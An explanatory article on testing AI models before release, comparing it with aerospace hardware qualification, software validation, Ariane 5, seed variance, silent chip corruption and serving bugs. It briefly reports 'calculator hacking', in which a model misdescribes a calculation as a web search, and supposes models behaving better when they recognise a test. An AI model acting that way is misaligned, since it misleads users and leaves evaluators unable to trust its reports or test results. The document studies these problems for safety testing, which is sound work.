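# Testing changes to AI models and their training before release, under conditions at least as harsh as deployment

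## What it means to test a change before release

In pre-release testing, a developer runs a new or altered AI model under conditions at least as hard as real use to find out how it will behave once the public can use it. The developer weighs the results when deciding whether to release the model. The idea of testing "at least as harshly as deployment" comes from engineers who build spacecraft and electronics, who have long tested hardware in a similar way and call it qualification.

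Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, it was a candidate model, a version that the developer is considering but has not committed to. As OpenAI explains in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's answer, have the candidate write a new one, and count the bad answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report that they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the measurements from real use. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is rather good, but one forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator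 and presents the step as a web search. The researchers expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Over a hundred million responses, that would mean 35,200 cases instead of the expected 1,700.

### How developers make and change a model

A language model is a neural network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into a guess at the next word or word fragment. The weights start out random. In the first training run, called pre-training, a program feeds the network an enormous amount of text, compares each guess with what actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. The resulting network can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant because a plausible continuation of a question may well be another question.

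Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it shapes how the model acts. Developers usually begin with examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a mechanical check, such as whether a piece of code runs. A well-known weakness of this method is that the model learns what earns the score, which may differ from what the grader's designers wanted. Researchers call the result reward hacking, and calculator hacking is one form of it.

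Training software saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. The weights differ between checkpoints, so the behaviour can differ too. A candidate model is one of these checkpoints, and a developer who tested an earlier one has, strictly speaking, tested a different model.

Users always interact with a model's weights through a larger system. The developer puts a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before each conversation and may give the model tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. A model that works through a task over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return, is an agent. Serving software spreads requests across the hardware and picks each word from the model's predictions. The developer can change any of these parts without changing the weights, and each change affects what the public gets. The deployment conditions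 consist of these parts, the users, their inputs, and the length and number of runs.

The calculator-hacking miss shows how much the test environment matters. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, so only the test environment could differ from the live service. Most of their largest errors, including this one, came from differences in the environment. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and its successor, although they caution that system prompt updates and other factors complicate that comparison.

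When developers release a model, they commonly publish a system card, a document that reports the tests and the known risks. Some of the tests put the model in rare and difficult situations to see how well it performs, while others try to find out what it will do wrong in ordinary use, and how often. OpenAI's system cards, for instance, give results on prompts from real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model scores worse than the previous version, a property that used to be satisfactory has probably deteriorated, which is called a regression. The score is a much weaker guide to how many users will see the fault, because the prompts are not a representative sample of what users ask.

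### Qualification, acceptance and margin

Hardware engineers start from the environment in which their product has to work. For a satellite, this includes the shaking and noise of launch. Launches vary, so engineers need to define the worst conditions they expect. NASA's *Payload Vibroacoustic Test Criteria* (2026) defines this as the level that should cover 95 per cent of cases, estimated at 50 per cent confidence. The object under test can also change its own environment. A bulky satellite leaves little room between itself and the rocket's nose fairing, which raises the noise inside, and NASA requires engineers to adjust the expected level accordingly. AI developers face a similar problem because, as OpenAI warns, people may use a more capable model differently from the old one.

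The margin is the amount by which a test exceeds the expected environment, and its size depends on the purpose of the test. Engineers run a qualification test on a prototype that will never fly, to find out whether the design is fit for service. They then run an acceptance test on each unit built to the qualified design, to check for workmanship faults such as a bad solder joint or a loose fastener. This test is milder because the unit still has to do its job afterwards. The table gives the main levels from NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021), where "limit" means the maximum expected in flight.

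| Test | Qualification of a prototype | Acceptance of a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Random vibration | Limit + 3 dB, 2 minutes per axis | Limit, 1 minute per axis |
| Structural load | 1.25 × limit | 1.0 × limit |
| Simulated shock | 1.4 × limit, twice per axis | Limit, once per axis |
| Temperature in vacuum | 10 °C beyond the predicted extremes | 5 °C beyond the predicted extremes |

Decibels express a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where a power ratio of R is 10 × log₁₀ R decibels. Three decibels is therefore a ratio of 10^0.3, or nearly 2, so the prototype takes twice the vibration power at every frequency. Acceleration grows with the square root of power, so the shaking is about 1.4 times as strong. In NASA's minimum vibration test for small components, for example, the level rises by 3 dB per octave, so it doubles in each of the two octaves between 20 and 80 hertz, from 0.01 g²/Hz to 0.04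 g²/Hz.

Qualification tests are longer as well as stronger than acceptance tests. NASA vibrates a prototype for two minutes and a flight unit for one. If the design will fly again N times, the qualification test lasts 2 + 0.5N minutes, so ten reflights require seven minutes of vibration. Projects that cannot afford a spare prototype test the flight article itself at the qualification level, but only for the acceptance duration. NASA calls this a protoflight test, and it is the normal case at Goddard. It avoids the need for a separate prototype but demonstrates less about fatigue.

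These margins are more a matter of convention than their precision suggests. *Development of Vibroacoustic and Shock Design and Test Criteria*, a standard from NASA's own Marshall Space Flight Center, adds no margin above the maximum predicted environment in qualification. It does define that maximum more strictly, at 97.5 per cent instead of 95, and it sets acceptance tests 6 dB lower, at a quarter of the power. If flight levels in decibels follow a bell curve, the stricter percentage raises the maximum by only about a third of a standard deviation. Marshall's qualification test is then the gentler of the two unless the standard deviation across flights exceeds about 9 dB.

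Welch (2026), in *Introduction & Application of SSC-S-016*, explains how engineers set temperature margins under the US Space Force's test standard. They predict the hottest and coldest temperatures that a unit will reach, then widen the range by 11 °C at each end to get the acceptance range. They use 11 °C because, in three decades of flight data, a margin of this size covered about 95 per cent of the differences between predicted and actual temperatures. For qualification, they add another 10 °C at each end. By default, an electronic unit must pass acceptance from −24 to +61 °C and qualification from −34 to +71 °C, or wider ranges if the predictions require them.

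The 11 degrees are a measured forecasting error. The further 10 rest on weaker evidence: contractors generally agreed that hardware could take that much extra stress without damage or a serious loss of service life or performance. OpenAI's factor of 1.5, like the 11 degrees, measures how far predictions have missed, but it is based on a handful of releases and does not show a few very large misses.

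Making a test harsher doesn't always make it better. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center does not want qualification tests to exceed a design's safety margins or to cause failures that could never happen in flight. For example, a bracket might snap on the shaker because of a resonance that its real mounting would damp. NASA therefore lets engineers lower the vibration at particular frequencies when they can show what the part would experience in flight.

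### Tests to failure

Highly accelerated life testing, or HALT, has no pass mark. Engineers take a prototype early in development and raise the stress in steps, far beyond what they expect in use, until it breaks. The test chambers can run from −100 to +200 °C, change temperature by 50 °C or more a minute, and shake the product in every direction at once. After each failure, the engineers find out why it happened, repair the prototype if they can, and continue to the next weakest point. They end up with a list of weak points, the limits within which the product still works, and the limits beyond which it does not recover.

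HALT does not give a failure rate or a lifetime. To estimate years of service from a short, harsh test, an engineer needs a formula linking stress to wear and must know which kind of wear will make the product fail.

The closest equivalent in AI is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into misbehaving by any means they can think of. A successful attack exposes a weakness for the developer to repair, but it does not show how often ordinary users will run into that weakness, just as a capacitor cracking at 180 °C does not show how often capacitors fail in normal use on a desk. OpenAI replayed conversations to try to measure that frequency. The company presents the method as an addition to red-teaming because replay cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

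### The severity assumption

Passing a test at +71 °C gives confidence in a unit that will sit at 40 °C because the test is harsher than the use. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center gives this reason for its test programme, which provides confidence in the design "since the test environments are more severe than expected during the mission". The claim that a test was "at least as harsh as deployment" relies on the same reasoning. It requires that the tester can tell which of two conditions is more severe, and that failure never becomes less likely as severity rises.

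Let p(c) be the probability of failure under conditions c. If conditions h are at least as harsh as conditions m, we assume that p(m) ≤ p(h). Any upper bound the tests put on p(h) then also applies to p(m), so the tester doesn't need to test under m. But a failure under h doesn't show whether the change would also have failed under m.

Even for hardware, test conditions can't always be ranked on a single scale from mild to harsh. Welch and McCarthy (2020), in *Tailoring of SMC-S-016 (2014), Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage, and Space Vehicles*, let a manufacturer use the record of earlier units to shorten the tests of a new one under certain conditions. The earlier units must have gone through environments at least as severe as the intended ones in both strength and duration. A unit that was shaken harder but for less time does not count, because neither exposure is at least as severe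 as the other in both respects. The manufacturer, facility and tools must also be the same, and if a change is large enough to require a new qualification, the tests for that qualification can't be shortened.

A test for one kind of stress cannot replace a test for another. Welch notes that rapid hot-and-cold cycling in air is very good at exposing thermal stress but will not reveal electrical arcing or the release of gas from materials, which show up only in a vacuum. In his figures, thermal tests account for 58 per cent of the failures found in testing single units, and vibration and shock tests for another 25 per cent. He regards all the tests as necessary, however few failures each one finds, because each can reveal something the others miss. When engineers say that a test was harsher than flight, they mean that they checked each respect that matters separately and the test was harsher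 in all of them.

For a trained model, both parts of the assumption need checking. The first can fail because conversations have no obvious measure of harshness comparable to degrees or decibels. A prompt written to extract forbidden content is harder than an everyday request in one respect, yet it may never lead the model to open a browser, and calculator hacking appears only when the model opens one. OpenAI found this behaviour by auditing answers to ordinary conversations, and argues that realistic contexts can reveal faults that narrower test sets miss. The second part can fail if the model recognises a harsh test as a test and behaves better as a result. Then p(h) may be lower than p(m), and a pass under the harsh conditions is no longer evidence about the mild ones.

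## How physical components, software and trained models differ under test

Testing beyond expected conditions suits the way physical parts fail. Conventional software fails for other reasons, and a trained model resembles software in some respects and a manufactured part in others. An AI service contains all three, in its chips, serving software and weights. The table compares all three on five points that affect what a test can show.

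| | Physical component | Conventional software | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does it fail? | Wear and random faults | Design errors that certain inputs trigger | Learned behaviour that goes wrong on certain inputs |
| Do copies differ? | Yes, slightly | No | Copies of the weights don't, but separate training runs do |
| Does stress bring failure sooner? | Often, by a factor that engineers can estimate | Only if it reaches the triggering inputs | Only if it reaches the triggering inputs |
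| Does a small change have a small effect? | Usually | Not reliably | Not reliably, even if the average score hardly moves |
| Does a spare help? | Yes, if faults are independent | Not if it runs the same code | Not much if it has the same weights |

### Physical parts wear out

When engineers plot a product's failure rate against its age, they usually get a curve shaped like a bathtub. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this curve into three periods. The rate starts high and falls over the first weeks or months as the badly made units fail. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and rises again as materials wear out.

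Few manufacturers can wait for the wear-out period. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes a satellite project with eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. One way to save time is to use the product more often. A washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week should last about 10 months at 112 loads a week, if more frequent use doesn't change the number of loads it can survive.

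A satellite component that already runs all day needs another method, and the usual one is heat. Many electronic parts fail because of slow chemical reactions or the slow movement of atoms through a material, and both go faster at higher temperatures. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours in use that one hour of testing represents:

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tuse − 1/Tstress)]

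Ea is the activation energy, the energy barrier the reaction must cross. k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. For example, a failure might have an activation energy of 0.7 eV in a part that runs at 55 °C (328 K) in use and 125 °C (398 K) in the test. Ea/k is about 8,123 K, and the difference between the reciprocals of the two temperatures is about 0.000536 per kelvin. Their product is 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78, so a 1,000-hour test is equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or almost nine years.

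The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. With 0.5 eV, the same 1,000 hours represent 2.6 years, and with 1.0 eV they represent 57 years. NIST gives a typical range from 0.3 or 0.4 up to 1.5 eV, depending on the materials and how the part fails, so an engineer who doesn't know how it will fail can't convert test hours into years.

The formula also requires that heat produce the same failures as normal use, only sooner. It doesn't cover metal that cracks from repeated bending, for instance. A part that can fail in several ways needs a separate factor for each. Suppose that at 125 °C corrosion (0.7 eV) destroys a part after 1,000 hours, while a slow leak (0.3 eV) would take 5,000. The engineers see only corrosion and predict almost nine years of service at 55 °C. But the factor for the leak is only about 6.5, so the leak destroys the part after about 32,000 hours, or less than four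 years.

Heat can also cause failures that would never happen in use, and Escobar and Meeker mention a manufacturer's costly effort to remove one. They warn that if nobody understands the underlying physics or has long experience with similar parts, a curve that fits the high-temperature data very well can still make nonsensical predictions at normal temperatures.

Physical faults are partly random, so spares help. If each of two pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission and the failures are independent, both fail in one mission in a million. A shared cause, such as a bad batch of seals, makes it more likely that both fail.

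### Software has design faults

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates the software in medical devices. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) traces the vast majority of software problems to errors in design and development. Manufacturing software just means copying it, and it is easy to check that a copy is exact. Software also doesn't wear out, and it may improve with age as developers find and remove defects.

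A program takes different paths depending on its inputs, and a defect can sit for years on a path nobody has used. Heating the computer won't reveal it. Running the program more often helps only if the extra runs include an input that triggers the defect, so repeating the same calculation a million times adds almost nothing. Software also fails without the warning signs that some hardware gives, such as the noise of a worn bearing.

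A bracket made 1 per cent thinner is usually about 1 per cent weaker, or a little more, but one wrong character in a program can stop it working altogether. The FDA examined 3,140 recalls of medical devices between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of these, or 79 per cent, developers had introduced the defect when they changed the software after its first release. Tests of the first version therefore protect users only until the software changes, though the figures don't show that a change is riskier than a first version, since a product may go through many changes. The FDA wants developers to analyse how even a small change affects the whole system, and to retest the parts that they didn't change but might have disturbed. Later FDA guidance supplements the document that gives this advice, and replaces only its section on production and quality-system software.

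Aviation has separate standards for physical and software failures, both from the US standards body RTCA. DO-160 sets out how to test airborne equipment against its environment, including temperature, vibration, humidity and lightning. DO-178C covers how developers specify, write, review and test the software inside, with stricter requirements where a failure would have worse consequences. At the highest level, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A flight computer normally has to satisfy both standards, because neither one's methods would find both a loose connector and a wrong line of code.

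### Ariane 5

On the first Ariane 5 rocket, equipment that had passed harsh environmental tests failed because of its software. On 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after lift-off, the rocket lost all information about its orientation, swerved and broke up. Two inertial reference systems, each with its own computer, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

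The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a function that aligned the sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped at the last moment, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the function, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

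The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value went over the limit. The engineers had identified seven variables where this kind of error could occur, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed that physics limited the values or that there was a large margin of safety, as there was on Ariane 4.

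The specification told the computer to shut down after any such error. The designers had random hardware faults in mind, where a shutdown makes sense because a healthy spare can take over. But the spare ran the same software on the same flight, and it had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

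The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, including under environmental conditions harsher than engineers expected on Ariane 5. But nobody had tested it with the new rocket's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave the flight path data out of the specification. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced both units with software models, partly because they considered the real units already fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software in a simulation with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

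The Ariane 5 tests were harsher than flight in heat and vibration but milder in horizontal velocity, the condition that led to the failure. The software's long record on Ariane 4 didn't show that it would work here, because none of those flights had reached Ariane 5's values. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board also criticised the view that software is correct until it is shown to be faulty. It recommended that engineers treat software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

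### One recipe can produce different models

A model's weights are stored in a file, so a computer can copy them exactly and confirm the copy by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from the file's contents. The weights don't wear out, though the model's answers may become less useful when changes in the world alter its deployment conditions.

Developers choose a trained model's architecture, training data and training procedure, but they don't write its behaviour as programmers do with ordinary software. Many different sets of weights can do well on the same training data. Which set a training run produces depends partly on chance, because the starting weights are random and the order of the examples usually is too.

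*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes experiments on groups of models trained in the same way except for the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Within each group, the models scored almost equally on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, so the ordinary scores could not be used to identify the better models. For example, models that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina were similarly accurate on images from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied more from model to model on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

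Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) give more recent figures for a language model in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They mainly studied faulty hardware, but for comparison they also did two training runs on healthy machines with different seeds. Both runs started from Mistral-7B, a pre-trained model with about 7 billion weights, and trained it further on sets of multiple-choice questions.

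| Question set | Accuracy, first seed | Accuracy, second seed | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.5% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 83.8% | 86.3% | 18.7% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 38.8% | 56.8% |

On MathQA, the two models' accuracies differ by less than two percentage points, but the models disagree on more than half the questions. Some of this disagreement must come from guessing, since both score below 40 per cent. On OpenBookQA, where both models are fairly good, they disagree on almost one question in five. The questions in both tests are ordinary ones. Both runs began with the same pre-trained weights, so the comparison leaves out any variation that pre-training would add.

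The CosmosQA figures also suggest that a second model used as a spare would fail to catch about 70 per cent or more of the first one's mistakes. The two models got 9.2 and 10.5 per cent of the questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1 per cent. But their answers differ on only 6.7 per cent of questions, so only one model is wrong on at most 6.7 per cent. At least 13 of the combined 19.7 percentage points of error must therefore come from questions that both got wrong. Each of those questions is counted twice, so both models were wrong on at least 6.5 per cent of all questions, compared with the 9.2 per cent that the first model got wrong.

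Two models from different developers may share fewer errors, but a tester has to measure the overlap before multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Copies of the same weights share nearly all their errors. They can still answer the same prompt differently, because the software that runs them usually picks words partly at random. A second attempt can therefore correct an occasional slip, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

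A difficult prompt is more like a rare input to a program than like heat, because stress doesn't age a model. A developer can run a million conversations in a day, as the bearing's tester runs 112 loads a week, and will find common faults sooner if the conversations resemble real ones. But there is no equivalent of the Arrhenius equation for converting a 5 per cent failure rate on hostile prompts into a rate for everyday requests.

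### What counts as a design and what counts as a unit

Hardware engineers qualify a design and then run acceptance tests on each unit. Software developers have to qualify each version, but they need only a checksum to accept a copy. If a trained model's recipe were equivalent to a design and each training run to a unit, a developer could test the first model thoroughly and later ones only lightly, to check that training had gone normally.

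The experiments with different seeds are a good reason not to do this. All the models looked alike on ordinary test data, which is roughly equivalent to a light test, but they differed under stress. Each training run therefore needs its own qualification tests, even if the recipe hasn't changed, and so does each checkpoint the developer might release. Once a checkpoint has passed, its copies need only a checksum and a check that the serving system runs them correctly.

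However, a second training run produces the same weights as the first if engineers fix every random choice and the exact order of the arithmetic. Ma and colleagues trained this way and confirmed that their healthy machines all gave identical results. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), deterministic training also lets engineers produce equivalent checkpoints from any number of runs. The seed and the order of the data are then part of the design, so a developer who changes either has to qualify the result as a new design.

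One advantage models have over hardware is that testing doesn't damage their weights. NASA keeps its protoflight tests short because the tested unit still has to fly afterwards. A developer can run the harshest tests on one copy of a model for as long as the budget allows, then release an identical copy.

### Chips that silently compute wrong results

Like other physical parts, the chips that train and run a model wear out and fail at random. Some failing chips keep running and return wrong numbers without an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta (2022) lists age and variations in temperature among the causes. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that a permanent defect can show only occasionally, because it takes a certain amount of heat or electrical stress to activate it. Computer memory usually has codes that detect and correct errors, but according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2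 Technical Report* (2026), these codes don't cover the circuits that do the arithmetic.

Such errors are rare for one chip but fairly regular in a large training run. Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and six interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* attributes 37 unexpected interruptions, or 5.5 per cent, in a later job to silent corruption and other numerical errors, which staff often had to investigate by hand. That job ran on about 32,000 GPUs, the accelerator chips normally used for training. These counts exclude corruption that nobody noticed.

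Operators screen for bad chips by repeating what amounts to an acceptance test. Ma and colleagues describe the procedure at one cloud provider. The manufacturer tests the chips, and more tests follow once the machine is assembled. In the data centre, the provider stresses the computing units and the connections between them, then trains a small language model and compares every result with a stored correct answer. It tests the machine again whenever a customer returns it. The tests must be repeated because some machines passed at first and began to fail only after they had been used for training.

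Meta (2025) uses a tool called Fleetscanner to test machines during maintenance, covering the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Another tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside real work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for suspicious patterns in the errors of ordinary programs instead of running tests, and Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41 per cent.

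Whether a defective chip produces noticeable errors depends on the work it is doing. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed the cloud provider's screening, and three of them made no errors in one of the training experiments. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a defective machine that had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier training runs because the numbers passing through the network were smaller. The developers caught it by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, a method they use to find faulty machines.

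Close observation can make a fault show up less often. When Ma and colleagues compared one of their faulty machines with a healthy one after every block of computation, the faulty machine produced errors very infrequently over 4,000 training steps. When they compared the two only once per step, its results were wrong at every step. The frequent comparisons had slowed the chips down, and the lighter load probably activated the defect less often.

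**Effects on training.** In the same study, the errors were mostly small. A training step adjusts the weights according to a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of each adjustment. On the worst machine, the errors were at most 5.1 per cent of the gradient's overall size. The training loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, was nearly identical on healthy and faulty machines, but their weights drifted apart. The drift happened at a similar rate on most machines, whether errors were frequent or rare. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and its weights started to drift as soon as errors began. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only has to push training onto a different path, and that the training process then widens the gap.

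The resulting models usually differed from the healthy one no more than a model trained with another seed would. In one serious exception, a machine's loss jumped suddenly near the end of training on CosmosQA, and the model it produced got every question wrong. Two other machines had similar jumps in the middle of training but recovered. Any test of the finished checkpoint would reveal a failure this complete, but it might miss the smaller differences.

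Faulty machines are hard to find, so other researchers insert errors into healthy ones. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits during training, mostly in a small model with 60 million weights. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, explain why these can be so damaging. If exponent bit j changes from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of 2^(2^j), so for j = 5 it becomes about four billion times as large. A change from 1 to 0 shrinks the number by the same factor, which does much less harm. Gradients tend to be small numbers with many zeros in the exponent, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them.

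The two studies disagree about errors in the forward pass, in which the network makes its predictions before the program calculates the gradient. Altenbernd and colleagues found that these errors had almost no lasting effect, but Xia and colleagues found lasting damage when they corrupted the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much attention the network pays to each earlier word. Errors in most other places caused a big jump in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but led to the largest differences at the end, so an operator who watches only for jumps would miss the worst cases.

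The amount of corruption may explain the disagreement, since Xia and colleagues altered 100,000 numbers at a time. Both experiments are stress tests, and neither shows how much damage to expect in an ordinary training run. Real faults may also differ from those in the experiments. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated defects in GPU circuits for more than three million simulator hours, and only a minority of the bit-flip errors were single-bit flips.

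Redundancy works better for chips than for software because a second chip of the same design is unlikely to have the same defect. Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and repeat the training step if the results differ. This and their other safeguards add 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. Repeating a calculation on the same chip catches temporary faults, but a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer twice. Ma and colleagues suggest that a spare group of machines could repeat the work of a different group at each step and compare gradients.

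Average loss is not enough to approve a new type of chip either, because models with nearly the same loss can give different answers. When Meta added AMD chips to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's, its engineers had to solve new problems, including silent corruption. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that training losses on the two makes afterwards agreed to within 0.3 per cent across tens of models. That is good evidence that training works on both, but a developer who moves a training run to other chips still has to test the resulting checkpoint. A chip can also become faulty after release and corrupt the answers of a model whose weights are intact. Testing the checkpoint cannot prevent this, so operators have to keep screening the machines that serve the model.

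## Deciding which tests a change needs

A release usually contains several changes at once. The developer may have trained a new checkpoint, rewritten the system prompt, added a tool and installed faster serving software. Running every test again after every small adjustment would cost too much, so the developer has to decide which earlier results still apply. A workable procedure has four steps:

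1. List everything that differs from the last version that passed its tests: weights, training data, graders, system prompt, tools, default settings, numerical precision, serving software and chips. Changes in use belong on the list too, such as the new flight path of the first Ariane 5.
2. Trace what each difference could affect. A search tool gives a model newer facts, but it also makes conversations longer and brings strangers' web pages into them.
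3. Repeat all the tests unless there is evidence that a change leaves some of the results intact. A measurement is better evidence than an engineer's expectation.
4. Put together the exact configuration that will ship and test it as a whole.

The last step is necessary because changes interact. Ten changes that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. Users will get only one or a few of these, so the developer can test those directly. If the result is bad, the developer can remove one change at a time, a method called ablation, which takes ten more runs and often reveals the cause. Ablation can miss a fault that either of two changes would cause on its own, since removing one leaves the other in place.

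The table applies the procedure to common kinds of change. It assumes that the last version passed a full set of tests.

| Change | What it could affect | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Any behaviour | The full set, including replayed conversations and earlier faults |
| New reward or training environment | Honesty and rule-following, even in tasks unlike the training tasks | The full set on the new checkpoint, with long agent tasks and chances to cheat |
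| New architecture | Any behaviour, and the tools that monitor it | Small runs, then checkpoints of the large run, then the full set |
| Lower numerical precision | Close choices between words, long answers, less common languages | Comparison of word probabilities with the original, then the hardest capability and safety tests |
| New system prompt or tool | Every task in which the prompt or tool is present | A broad set for each model that gets it, ablation of each prompt line, attacks through the tool's output |
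| New serving software or chip | Requests on certain machines, routes or loads | Comparison of outputs on every platform under real load, then tests through the public service |

Lowering a model's precision changes its weights, though it is easy to mistake for a change only in how the model is served. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version is much cheaper to run. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the developer has to round nearly every weight. Test results for the original model therefore don't automatically carry over to the compressed one.

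### Same weights, worse answers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping bugs in the serving infrastructure.

On 5 August, a routing error began to send about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens (words or word fragments). On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The share was much lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google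 Cloud's Vertex AI.

The error affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If each request independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has a 1 − 0.992^45, or 30 per cent, chance of having at least one misrouted. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so the requests weren't independent and some users got a series of bad answers.

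On 25 August, engineers misconfigured the TPU servers. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The engineers reversed the change on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to their deployment process.

The other bug had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the serving software, which picks each token at random from the most likely ones, sometimes dropped the most likely token when running on TPUs. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, moved some operations to 32 bits. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4005, for example, both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format but remain distinct in 32 bits. Parts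 of the program could therefore rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025, the engineers deployed new code that fixed the precision problem, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. The engineers knew they were removing the workaround, so the removal would have been on any list of changes, but they didn't know it would expose this fault, and only a test under the right load could have revealed it.

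Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial release to a small group all failed to catch the bugs in time. Anthropic says that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. It also says that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and that symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

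Averages hide this kind of fault. Suppose a routing error cuts the success rate on affected requests from 80 to 40 per cent. If the error affects 0.8 per cent of requests, the overall success rate falls by 0.32 percentage points. Nobody would notice that drop on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, which has a standard error of about 1.3 points at that success rate. If the error affects 16 per cent of requests, the drop is 6.4 points, which the benchmark would probably detect, but only if its questions go through the same router as users' requests. Anthropic now intends to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system.

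Another way to check new serving software is to give the old and new versions the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token, after all filtering. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the difference at one position is

D = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

where the sum runs over all tokens t. D is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. If rounding changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.88 and 0.12, D is 0.02. If a bug drops the first token, D is 0.90. But a bug that strikes once in 10,000 positions adds only 0.00009 to the average, so testers should look at the largest differences as well as the mean. They should also make the comparison on every type of chip and at the batch sizes used in production, since Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only at some of them.

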